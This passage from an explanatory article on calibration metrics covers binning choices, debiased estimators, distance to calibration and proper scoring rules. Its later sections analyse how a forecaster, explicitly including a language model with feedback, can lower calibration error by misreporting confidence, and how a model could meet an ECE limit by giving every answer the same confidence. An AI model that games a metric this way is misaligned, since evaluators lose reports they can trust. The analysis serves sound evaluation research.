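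The noise also affected which recalibration method looked best. The study compared three methods on each of the ten models. The standard measure picked out the same method as the study's best estimate of the true error for only three models, while an alternative measure designed for the study did so for seven. The alternative uses bins with equal numbers of cases and keeps adding bins until the observed frequencies stop rising from each bin to the next. Every fitted accuracy curve in the study rose with confidence, as this measure assumes, so the comparison may make it look better than it is.

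In another simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. These results also cast doubt on training methods that estimate calibration error from 128 examples at a time.

### Equal-width or equal-mass bins?

Equal-width bins work poorly when confidence is concentrated near 1, as it is for many neural networks. Nixon and colleagues point out that one or two bins then contribute most of the ECE. Errors can cancel inside those crowded bins, while the nearly empty ones add noise.

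Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of cases, consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error, especially for models with the most skewed confidence. But Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that an equal-mass bin may have to cover a wide range of probabilities where forecasts are sparse. The bin edges also depend on the forecasts, so two models on the same test usually get different bins.

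Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives a formula for the largest number of equal-width bins that still allows a reliable test. It applies to forecasts of continuous quantities, where the test is whether outcomes fall evenly across their forecast distributions. If an analyst wants to detect an error of size ε with n cases, and allows the rates of false alarms and misses to add up to R, the maximum is

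$$\frac{n^2\varepsilon^4}{8\,[\Phi^{-1}(1-R/2)]^2},$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 5,000 cases, an error of 0.127 and R = 0.1, it allows 303 bins. In Kipnis's example, the miscalibration goes up and down 50 times between 0 and 1. With 50 bins, each bin would hold one full cycle and the error would cancel completely, while 303 bins preserve about 96% of it. The formula gives an upper limit, but the smallest safe number depends on a pattern that the analyst doesn't know in advance.

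### Choosing the bins after seeing the results

The ten rain forecasts used earlier to introduce ECE show how much an evaluator can change the measured error by choosing different bins. The forecasts and outcomes are the same throughout this table.

| Number of bins | ECE, equal width | ECE, equal mass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.19 or 0.23 | 0.29 |

Ten equal-width bins can produce two different measured errors here because some forecasts are exactly 0.10, the edge between two bins. Kumar and colleagues put these forecasts in the lower bin, which gives an error of 0.23. The bins in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) would put them in the upper one, which gives 0.19. This can matter for verbalized confidence, since people and language models often state round numbers.

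Ten days is an extreme case, but the same problem affects larger samples. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) regroups 123 rain forecasts from 1920 into ten, five and two bins, and concludes that two bins lose too much information. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) warns that different bins can make calibration plots of the same forecasts look drastically different. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) calls the choice of bins "fairly arbitrary" and warns that it lets analysts "fudge results", on purpose or not.

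An evaluator can even change which model scores better by choosing the bins. Suppose model A is the forecaster who predicts 0.61 and 0.69, and model B always predicts 0.62 when the true frequency is 0.65. With a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, A has an ECE of 0 and B has an ECE of 0.03. Halving the bin width raises A's ECE to 0.10 and leaves B's at 0.03.

Nixon and colleagues tested how often such reversals happen by ranking eight recalibration methods for one image classifier under 32 versions of calibration error. The versions came from five choices with two options each:

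- equal-width or equal-mass bins
- the top class only or every class
- all classes pooled or each class measured separately
- all probabilities or only those above 0.01
- absolute or squared gaps

Six of the eight methods ranked first under at least one version of ECE. Temperature scaling ranked first under ordinary ECE, but it fell to fifth when only the bins changed, from equal-width to equal-mass. The table gives only the rankings, so some of the gaps between methods may have been small.

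They also varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and compared the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. The rankings were more stable with equal-mass bins, but they still depended a lot on the number of bins.

Fixing the bins before seeing the outcomes prevents this kind of selection. It doesn't prevent cancellation or noise, so reporting the error for several numbers of bins also helps.

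### Why a tiny change can cause a large jump

Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days and a forecaster says 0.5 every day. Exact ECE is zero. Now suppose the forecaster says 0.501 on the wet days and 0.499 on the dry ones. The forecasts have moved by only 0.001, but it always rains after 0.501 and never after 0.499, so exact ECE rises to 0.499. The Brier score falls only from 0.25 to 0.249.

The jump happens because the small change splits the 0.5 forecasts into two groups. They used to share one group, in which it rained 50% of the time, and now it rains 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other. The new forecasts perfectly distinguish rain from no rain, but their stated probabilities are far too close to 50%.

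The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an example in which forecasts are spread evenly over a range of width ε centered on 0.5. The event always happens after forecasts in the middle half of the range and never after the rest. Exact ECE is 0.5 however small ε is. Always forecasting 0.5 would reduce it to zero. With two bins that meet at 0.5, binned ECE is only ε/4, so a low binned ECE doesn't show that exact ECE is low.

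### What more data can't settle

Using narrower bins as the sample grows eventually solves the problem for any particular forecaster, but nobody can know in general how much data is enough.

Suppose a procedure must give an upper limit on exact ECE that is right at least 95% of the time, whatever the true frequencies are. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if forecasts never repeat, this limit must be no lower than the true average of |y − f| at least 95% of the time. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this average is 1/3, so the procedure can't certify an ECE below 1/3, even with ten million cases.

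The proof uses a very large pool of cases, each with a unique forecast. If the pool is the whole population, every forecast has an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so exact ECE equals the average of |y − f|. A much smaller sample from the pool will almost never contain the same case twice, so no procedure can distinguish it from a sample from a calibrated forecaster.

Chatterjee and Barber adapt this result to estimates of squared calibration error. If a model's forecasts cover some range around 0.5, any estimator's average estimate will be wrong by at least about 0.125 for some true frequencies, however large the sample.

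A model that outputs only a few distinct probabilities avoids the problem of choosing bins, because its forecasts repeat. Histogram binning produces such a model. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with K bins and n calibration cases, the model's exact ECE averages at most √(K/(2n)), or 0.07 for ten bins and 1,000 cases. Temperature scaling can't have such a guarantee, because it never maps two different forecasts to the same probability.

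Kumar and colleagues combined the two approaches by fitting a smooth curve, then replacing its values in each bin with their average. With 100 bins, their method's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and about a fifth of histogram binning's on ImageNet. Merging forecasts can still reduce resolution somewhat.

### Subtracting the noise

If the analyst keeps the bins, the noise is easiest to remove from the squared gap, which the reliability term also uses. For a bin of n cases, the debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of what chance adds on average:

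$$(\bar{f}-\bar{y})^2 - \frac{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}{n-1}.$$

If 54 of 100 events given a probability of 0.5 happen, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0025, so the corrected estimate is slightly negative. For a calibrated forecaster, the negative and positive estimates average out to zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that with the correction, the number of cases needed for an accurate estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in direct proportion. But the correction can't detect errors that cancel inside a bin.

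In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) use a debiased estimator to put a margin of error around the squared calibration error. They found that intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the data, missed the true value too often, especially when calibration error was small. If their own interval includes zero, the data can't distinguish the model from a calibrated one, which may only mean that the sample is too small.

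Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins by sorting the n cases by forecast and comparing neighbors:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-f_i)(y_{i+1}-f_{i+1}).$$

Neighbors have nearly the same forecast, so they usually have nearly the same true gap. Chance affects each outcome independently, so its effect on the product averages out, leaving roughly the square of the gap. On average, this estimate does not exceed the true squared error, but it can be too low if the gap changes sign so quickly that neighbors often have gaps of opposite sign.

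The neighbor method came closer to the reference error than binning did in tests on four models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Using one bin for every 20 reviews made the binned estimate too high at every sample size, while using ten bins worked well for only two of the four models. The reference was a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews, so it wasn't a completely independent check.

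The method also provides a test for perfect calibration, but the test needs a lot of data. For 1,000 forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, the method's formula implies that the test has only a 50% chance of detecting a root-mean-square error of about 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level.

### Letting the data choose the groups

CORP merges neighboring forecasts until the observed frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise, which sorts the ten rain forecasts into four groups. The three lowest have an observed frequency of 0, the next three (0.15 and both 0.30s) have 1/3, the two 0.70s have 1/2, and the two 0.90s have 1. Replacing the forecasts with these frequencies lowers the Brier score from 0.1525 to 0.1167. The difference, 0.036, is the miscalibration term, and everyone who runs CORP on these forecasts gets the same value.

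CORP assumes that the event is more frequent after higher forecasts. The forecaster who says 0.61 and 0.69 breaks this assumption, since the event is less common after 0.69. CORP merges the two groups and gives both a frequency of 0.65. The miscalibration term is then 0.0064, and its square root is 0.08, which is below the true error of 0.10. Noise still inflates the term in small samples.

Kernel smoothing replaces bins with weighted averages. To estimate the frequency at 0.61, it gives most weight to outcomes whose forecasts were close to 0.61 and less to those further away. This removes the bins' sharp edges, but the analyst still has to choose how quickly the weights fall, which involves the same tradeoff between cancellation and noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, one based on kernel smoothing had the smallest bias for perfectly calibrated models but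 the largest for models with realistic errors.

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* proposes measuring calibration without bins, by adding up the differences between outcomes and forecasts, from the lowest forecast to the highest, and dividing by the number of cases. One version of the error is the furthest this running total gets from zero. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that such totals are hard to interpret.

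### Distance to calibration and smooth calibration error

Two other measures avoid the jump by changing the definition of the error. Distance to calibration is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \min_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|g-f|.$$

The distance to calibration can't exceed exact ECE, because replacing each forecast with its observed frequency is one way to make the forecasts calibrated. A smaller change is often enough. Changing the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 to 0.5 calibrates them and moves each by only 0.001, so their distance to calibration is at most 0.001. The distance can't change by more than the average change in the forecasts.

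Smooth calibration error gives each forecast a weight w(f) between −1 and 1, and chooses the weights that make the average error as large as possible:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,w(f)\,(y-f)\,].$$

The weights of two forecasts can't differ by more than the forecasts do. Without that restriction, the best weights would be 1 where forecasts are too low and −1 where they are too high, which gives the exact ECE. Chatterjee and Barber describe the two measures as equivalent, meaning that one is small whenever the other is, though their values can be quite different.

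Distance to calibration, unlike exact ECE, can be certified without assumptions about the true frequencies, but the guarantee is weak. With 10,000 cases and 50 bins, the formulas of Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantee only that the 95% upper limit for a perfectly calibrated forecaster will average at most 0.135. The typical limit would be lower.

A user may still suffer from tiny changes that a metric ignores. Suppose the forecaster mixes up the labels and says 0.499 on the 50 wet days and 0.501 on the 50 dry ones. Someone who pays L/2 for protection whenever the forecast is above 0.5 spends 25L on the dry days and loses 50L on the wet ones, for a total of 75L. Never protecting would cost 50L. The distance to calibration is still only 0.001, so it doesn't limit the user's losses the way exact ECE does.

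### None of these repairs rewards resolution

This table gives each measure's value with unlimited data, assuming the forecaster can't divide the cases any further. For CORP, the value is the square root of the miscalibration term.

| Measure | 0.61 and 0.69 | 0.499 and 0.501 | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0.10 | 0.499 | 0 |
| ECE with ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.499 | 0 |
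| Largest running total | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| CORP miscalibration | 0.08 | 0.499 | 0 |
| Distance to calibration | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0 |

The constant forecaster gets a perfect score on every measure of miscalibration. Its debiased and neighbor-based estimates average zero, and kernel smoothing gives zero with unlimited data. Even the better estimates measure only miscalibration, so resolution has to be measured separately.

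CORP provides a measure of resolution, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call discrimination. They compared solar flare forecasts from NOAA and the Korean Space Weather Agency, whose miscalibration terms were almost the same, at 0.006 and 0.007. NOAA's discrimination was 0.073 and the Korean agency's was 0.035, which accounted for nearly all of the difference between their Brier scores of 0.144 and 0.184.

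## Can a forecaster lower its calibration error by misreporting its beliefs?

Even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event can often get a lower calibration error by reporting something else. In a finite sample, chance raises an honest forecaster's error, and a well-chosen misreport can reduce or remove that error.

### Forecasts submitted all at once

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, by Hartline, Hu and Wu, gives an example with 1,000 towns whose chances of rain tomorrow are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Whether it rains in one town has no effect on the others, and the forecaster knows every chance exactly.

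If the forecaster is honest, no two forecasts are the same, so exact ECE compares each one with a single outcome of 0 or 1. The gap averages 0.48 and is at least 1/3 in every town, so ECE is at least 1/3 however many towns there are. If the forecaster says 0.5 everywhere, all the towns form one group, and ECE is the distance between the share of wet towns and one half. That distance is typically about 0.013 for 1,000 towns, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of towns, T, grows.

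The constant doesn't have to match the base rate. A forecaster who always reports 0.55 is miscalibrated, but has an ECE of about 0.05, well below the honest forecaster's.

Binning the forecasts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 15 equal-width bins, the honest forecasts fill five bins of about 200 towns each, and chance produces an ECE of about 0.028, which is still twice the error from forecasting 0.5 for every town.

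### Why averaging never raises the error

Hartline, Hu and Wu proved a general version of this result. Replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never increases exact ECE, binned ECE, smooth calibration error or distance to calibration, whatever the outcomes. A forecaster who cares only about one of these measures therefore takes no risk by averaging.

To see why, let f̄ be the average forecast and ȳ the base rate. A forecaster who always says f̄ has an error of |f̄ − ȳ| on all four measures. For the original forecasts, with the cases grouped by forecast as before,

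$$|\bar f-\bar y| = \Bigl|\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y_k)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|f_k-\bar y_k| = \mathrm{ECE}.$$

Gaps in opposite directions cancel on the left-hand side, as they do inside a wide bin. The same argument works for binned ECE, using the mean forecast in each bin.

Smooth calibration error is the largest weighted average error over all allowed sets of weights. Setting every weight to 1, or every weight to −1, is allowed, so the smooth error is at least |f̄ − ȳ|. Distance to calibration is also at least |f̄ − ȳ|, because any calibrated set of forecasts must average ȳ, and moving the average from f̄ to ȳ requires an average change of at least that size.

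Hartline, Hu and Wu also give an example with only two cases, presented here as two towns with a 25% and a 75% chance of rain. The table compares honest forecasts with forecasts of 50% for both towns.

| Outcome in the 25% town, 75% town | Probability | ECE, honest | ECE, always 0.5 | Smooth error, honest | Smooth error, always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, dry | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
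| rain, rain | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| dry, rain | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| rain, dry | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.234 | 0.188 |

Honest reporting doesn't give a lower calibration error than saying 0.5 in any row. Saying 0.5 does better even in the third row, which is the most likely outcome and the one where the honest forecaster's information pointed the right way in both towns. But honest reporting has the better expected Brier score, at 0.188 against 0.25.

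The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had raised a similar objection to calibration scores in 1985. He argued that in the short run such a score is improper, because it gives forecasters a reason to ignore some of their evidence. The frequency in a large, mixed group is easier to predict than the frequency in the small group that a case really belongs to, so a forecaster can look better calibrated by reporting the large group's frequency.

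For example, a doctor might have ten patients with a 10% risk of some complication and ten with a 50% risk. Reporting those risks honestly gives an expected ECE of about 0.10. Telling all 20 patients that their risk is 30% lowers it to about 0.07, but the patients would no longer know whether their risk is 10% or 50%. The expected Brier score would worsen from 0.17 to 0.21.

### Repairing the record

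A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can lower its calibration error even further. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which misreporting brings the error to exactly zero.

Days come in blocks of three. Rain on the first day depends on a fair coin flip, the second day is sure to be dry, and the third is sure to be wet. The forecaster knows all this. The strategic forecaster's reports depend on what happened on the first day:

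| | Coin flip | Sure to be dry | Sure to be wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategic forecaster, if the first day was wet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strategic forecaster, if the first day was dry | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In every block, the strategic forecaster says 0.5 exactly twice, once before a wet day and once before a dry one. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are always right. The record is therefore perfectly calibrated at the end of every block, however the coin lands. The calibration of the honest forecaster's 0.5 forecasts depends on luck, since 100 coin flips rarely give exactly 50 wet days. Over 300 days, that luck adds about 0.013 to the honest forecaster's ECE on average.

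The strategic forecaster lowers its calibration error by hiding some of what it knows. Its expected Brier score is 0.167, double the 0.083 it would get by reporting honestly, and its resolution is about half as high. A user who can protect against a loss of L for a quarter of L pays an average of 0.625L per block when following the strategic forecasts and 0.5L when following the honest ones. The extra cost comes from buying protection on days that were sure to be dry.

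The misreporting can also be much less obvious. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* gives a version in which the coin-flip days come first, then the sure dry days, then the sure wet ones. If 54 of 100 coin-flip days are wet, the forecaster only has to say 0.5 on eight of the dry days. Then 54 of the 108 days forecast at 0.5 are wet, which is perfect calibration. Those eight false forecasts raise the Brier score by less than 0.007.

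Haghtalab and colleagues also increase the honest forecaster's error by giving each uncertain day a slightly different chance of rain, between 1/4 and 3/4. The honest forecaster never repeats those probabilities, so its exact ECE stays above 1/12 however long the record gets. The strategic forecaster still says 0.5 on those days, corrects the record in the same way and still has an ECE of zero.

### How large is the reward for misreporting?

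Haghtalab and colleagues define the truthfulness gap as the difference between the error a forecaster gets by reporting its beliefs honestly and the lowest error it could achieve. They worked out this gap for most of the calibration measures in use. They total errors over T events, so dividing by T gives the averages used elsewhere.

| Measure | Total error with the best strategy | Total error with honest forecasts |
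|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | proportional to T |
| Maximum swap regret | 0 | proportional to T |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | at least of order √T |
| Distance to calibration | 0 | at least of order √T |
| Interval calibration error | 0 | at least of order √T |
| Laplace-kernel calibration error | 0 | at least of order √T |
| U-calibration error | at most a constant | at least of order √T |
| Brier score and other proper scores | no gap | no gap |

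Maximum swap regret is the most that any user with bounded payoffs could have gained by switching to the best fixed response to each forecast. U-calibration error is similar, but the comparison is with a single fixed forecast for all the events. Interval calibration error is a binned error with a penalty for wide bins. Laplace-kernel calibration error resembles smooth calibration error but restricts the weights differently.

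Each row describes a sequence of events chosen to make the gap large. For U-calibration, half of the events are coin flips and the rest are sure to happen. In a 240-day rain example, the forecaster deliberately overstates the 50% chance of rain as 62.5% on all 120 coin-flip days, and about 60 of them are wet. The forecaster then says 62.5% on about 40 of the sure wet days. That makes 100 wet days out of 160, or exactly 62.5%, and the forecaster can honestly say 100% from then on.

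Events that are certain make it easy for a forecaster to lower its calibration error by misreporting, but it can also do so without them. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, honest forecasts produce a total smooth calibration error of order √T, while some strategy keeps it to a power of log T.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 10,000 flips of a fair coin. The forecaster says 0.5 for the first 5,000, and 2,540 come up heads, which is 40 too many. The forecaster then switches to 0.51. Heads still come up half the time, so the surplus shrinks by 0.01 per flip on average and takes about 4,000 flips to disappear. The forecaster then starts again with the remaining flips. Smooth calibration error treats 0.5 and 0.51 as nearly the same forecast, so the early surplus and the later shortfall cancel. Exact ECE would count them separately,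 so switching to 0.51 would not lower the error.

A forecaster can gain little by misreporting in this example, though. An honest forecaster's average error over 10,000 coin flips is only about 0.004, so no strategy could improve it by more than that. The possible gain matters more when samples are small, when forecasts rarely repeat and the evaluator uses exact ECE, or when an optimizer is persistently searching for small gains. Haghtalab and colleagues also designed a measure that greatly weakens the incentive to misreport.

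### Calibrated on any sequence while knowing nothing

All the strategic forecasters described so far knew the true probabilities, or at least the average of their own forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomizes can bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies without this knowledge, whatever sequence of events occurs.

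If an opponent controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method, a forecaster who doesn't randomize will lose, because the opponent can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so the average error is at least that large. Always saying 50% doesn't help either, since the opponent could make it rain every day. A forecaster who chooses at random between 40% and 50%, for example, is harder to beat, because the opponent has to decide on the weather without knowing which forecast will be chosen.

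According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), Foster and Vohra finished a technical report on the result in 1991, but several journals rejected the paper without review, saying that the result "cannot be true". In 1995, Hart found a short proof that uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory.

The proof treats forecasting as a game that lasts T days, in which the forecaster can use only N evenly spaced probabilities. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, the game would be easy. Even if that strategy involved chance, the forecaster could work out each day's probability of rain and round it to the nearest allowed value. Two sources of error would remain:

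- Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N).
- Chance makes the number of wet days after a given forecast differ from its expected value. Over n days, the average difference is at most √n/2. Added up over N forecasts and divided by T, this comes to at most ½√(N/T).

If T is at least N³, the chance term is also at most 1/(2N), so the expected ECE is at most 1/N.

So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent. By the minimax theorem, in a finite game where the players can randomize, this implies that a single random strategy is good against every opponent, although the implication doesn't hold in general. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that keeps the expected ECE to at most 1/N whatever the opponent does. For an error of 0.1, 1,000 days are enough, and for 0.01, a million days are enough.

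Other researchers have since improved on this rate, but Hart cites a proof by Qiao and Valiant that an opponent can always force an error of at least about T^(−0.472), which shrinks slightly more slowly than sampling error.

### A method simple enough to do by hand

Hart's proof shows that a winning strategy exists but does not construct one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a strategy that needs only a tally of past forecasts.

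For each allowed forecast, the forecaster tracks the surplus, which is the number of wet days so far with that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. If it rained on 7 of the 10 days with a forecast of 40%, the surplus is 7 − 4 = 3. If it rained on 4 of the 10 days with a forecast of 50%, the surplus is 4 − 5 = −1.

If some forecast has a surplus of exactly zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, because the surplus can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, it must change from positive to negative between two neighboring forecasts. The forecaster picks between those two at random, with probabilities that make the surpluses cancel on average. In this example, it says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, because 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × (−1) = 0.

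Suppose it then rains. If the forecaster said 40%, the surplus of 3 gets worse, and if the forecaster said 50%, the shortfall of 1 gets better. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. To see how these effects balance, multiply the surplus for the chosen forecast by the error in the new one, which approximates half the change in the sum of squared surpluses:

$$\text{rain: } \tfrac14(3)(0.6)+\tfrac34(-1)(0.5)=0.075, \qquad \text{dry: } \tfrac14(3)(-0.4)+\tfrac34(-1)(-0.5)=0.075.$$

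The result is the same either way, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. The result is also small, because the two forecasts are close together. Foster and Hart show that with multiples of 10%, a slight variant of this method keeps the expected error to 5 percentage points in the long run, and finer grids reduce it further.

They call this "backcasting", because the forecaster only corrects past errors and doesn't try to predict tomorrow's weather. If the calibration measure blends nearby forecasts smoothly, the forecaster doesn't have to randomize. In the example, saying 47.5% every time the tally looks like this would work, even if the opponent saw the forecast before choosing the weather.

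Foster and Hart prove that calibrated forecasts like these also have a vanishing calibration error under every bounded proper score, so in the long run a user who follows them does at least as well as with any fixed action. Their Brier score ends up no worse than that of always forecasting the base rate, which the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance. But they aren't guaranteed to do better than that, even when the weather follows an obvious pattern.

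Foster and Hart suggest that this may make good calibration records a little less impressive. By June 2019, for example, the website FiveThirtyEight had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events, and 9% of them had happened. They argue that calibration on yes-or-no events is so easy to achieve that it shouldn't surprise anyone. They don't claim that FiveThirtyEight's forecasters were consciously hedging, and they point out that people also judge such forecasters by stricter measures like the Brier score.

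Seidenfeld had also criticized calibration as a long-run test, because any forecaster who has consistent beliefs and gets feedback is almost certain of being calibrated in the long run. Calibration therefore gives no reason to prefer one such forecaster's opinions to another's. Foster and Vohra's theorem goes further, since their forecaster doesn't need to have any opinions.

### Can a better test expose an ignorant expert?

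Forecasters who don't know the true probabilities are hard to catch, even with a cleverer test than calibration. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) considers any rule that takes a sequence of forecasts and outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. If the rule doesn't reject someone who reports the true probabilities, then someone who doesn't know them can produce forecasts that pass on every sequence of outcomes. The proof again uses a minimax theorem.

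*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) considers a tester who wants a true expert to pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are. If the test uses only the outcomes and forecasts so far, someone who knows nothing about the events can pass with a probability as close to 95% as they like, whatever the outcomes. Collecting more data doesn't prevent this. Shmaya proved a similar result for tests that use an infinite record, under a technical condition that practically any usable test meets.

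A very weak test shows how Bob can do this. Suppose Alice only checks whether Bob's average forecast is close to the overall frequency of rain. Bob can say 100% whenever his average has been too low and 0% whenever it has been too high. Whether or not it rains, each forecast then moves the total error toward zero or leaves it unchanged, so he eventually passes. Stricter tests require more complicated strategies, and the general proofs don't provide a practical way to find them.

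These theorems rely on several assumptions that real tests may not meet. Bob must know which test Alice will use, and Alice must be willing to accept any true expert, however strange the process that generates the weather. If she knew that every day had the same independent chance of rain, she could estimate that chance from the data herself and wouldn't need Bob.

Alice can also require Bob to commit in advance to a complete theory, which states the chance of rain after every possible history. She can then take into account claims such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after", even if tomorrow turns out dry. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that a true expert is likely to pass and that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing.

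Such a theory requires 1,023 forecasts for ten days of weather and more than a billion for 30 days. Nobody could write down a billion forecasts, but someone who hands over a deterministic forecasting program has in effect supplied them all.

These results don't apply to the Brier score because it isn't a pass-or-fail test that every true expert can pass. An expert who correctly gives each fair coin flip a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25, so any stricter pass mark would reject that expert. A pass mark of 0.25 would be useless, since anyone can get that score by always saying 50%. The Brier score can compare two forecasters on the same events, and Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should use it, not calibration alone, to test expertise.

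### What does each trick require?

The ways of misreporting differ in how much the forecaster has to know, and especially in whether they need feedback on earlier outcomes.

| Misreport | What the forecaster needs | Needs feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging its own forecasts | All of its forecasts before it submits any | No |
| Always giving the base rate | An estimate of the base rate | No |
| Repairing the record | Its past forecasts and the probabilities of coming events | Yes |
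| Hedging between neighboring forecasts | Its past forecasts and usually random numbers | Yes |

A language model that answers 1,000 questions in separate conversations can't adjust later forecasts to offset earlier calibration errors, because in each conversation it has no access to the confidence it gave in the others or to whether those answers were right. For the same reason, it can't average its forecasts.

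Giving the base rate is much easier, because it requires only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on that kind of question. A model can learn this estimate in training without anyone intending it.

Forecasters get feedback in other settings too. A person on a forecasting site sees how questions resolve, and so does an AI system with access to its own past forecasts. A model that answers a list of questions in one conversation, and is given the correct answer after each, could in principle do the same thing. Long delays make it harder to repair calibration error, because the forecaster may have to make many new forecasts before learning how the earlier ones turned out.

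An evaluator can therefore prevent both record repair and hedging by withholding all outcomes until the forecaster has submitted every forecast. The forecaster can still average its forecasts or give the base rate every time.

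## Why do proper scoring rules resist these tricks, and where do they fall short?

A strictly proper scoring rule removes the reward for averaging forecasts, giving the base rate or skewing new forecasts to repair a calibration record, because forecasters worsen their expected score whenever they report a probability other than the one they believe.

### Why honest reports score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports f. The expected Brier score is

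$$q(1-f)^2+(1-q)f^2=(f-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability, and the squared term is zero only when f equals q. Someone who believes 80% but says 90% therefore expects to score 0.01 worse.

For log loss, the expected score changes with the report at the rate

$$\frac{d}{df}\bigl[-q\ln f-(1-q)\ln(1-f)\bigr]=\frac{f-q}{f(1-f)}.$$

This is negative when f is below q and positive when f is above it, so the expected loss is again lowest only at f = q. If q is 80%, forecasting 90% raises the expected loss by 0.044.

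Both scores average over cases, and the score for one case doesn't depend on any other forecast or outcome. A run of bad luck therefore gives the forecaster no reason to shift later forecasts, and the evaluator has no bins to choose. In the example with 1,000 towns whose chances of rain run from 1/3 to 2/3, forecasting 0.5 for every town worsens the expected Brier score by the variance of the true chances, about 0.009.

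Merging groups lowers ECE because it removes most of the gaps that chance creates between forecasts and observed frequencies. This barely improves the Brier score, because chance inflates resolution, which is subtracted, by almost as much as it inflates reliability. Merging also discards real resolution, which makes the score worse. Always forecasting the base rate discards all of it, so the expected score rises to the full uncertainty term.

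This guarantee applies only to the expected score. The honest forecaster beats the one who always says 0.5 about 99.9% of the time with 1,000 towns, but only about 84% of the time with 100.

### Absolute error rewards false certainty

The absolute error |f − y| looks like a harmless alternative to the squared error, but its expected value is

$$q(1-f)+(1-q)f=q+(1-2q)f,$$

which is a straight line in f. If q is above one half, the line falls all the way to f = 1, and if q is below one half, the lowest point is f = 0. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from saying so and 0.30 from saying 100%.

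Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give a condition that exposes the problem. Let S₁(f) be the loss if the event happens and S₀(f) the loss if it doesn't. A smooth proper score must satisfy

$$(1-f)\,S_0'(f)+f\,S_1'(f)=0$$

for every f between 0 and 1. For the Brier score, the left side is 2f(1 − f) − 2f(1 − f), which is always zero. For absolute error it is 1 − 2f, which is zero only at 0.5.

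Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, nevertheless suggests absolute error as a calibration penalty for language models. Sahoo trained a model to agree with wrong answers, which raised its ECE slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. To discourage inflated confidence, Sahoo proposes subtracting a multiple of |f − y| from the reward, where f is the model's probability for its chosen answer. But a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive a smaller penalty on average by claiming 100% than by claiming 70%.

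Sahoo notes that the penalty is zero when confidence exactly matches correctness. The Brier score is also zero then, and the two differ only when the model is unsure whether it is right. Sahoo hasn't tested the proposal, but squaring the error would fix it. Sahoo also suggests keeping ECE at or below a set limit during training, but a model could meet that limit by giving every answer the same confidence.

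### Every proper score is a weighting of users

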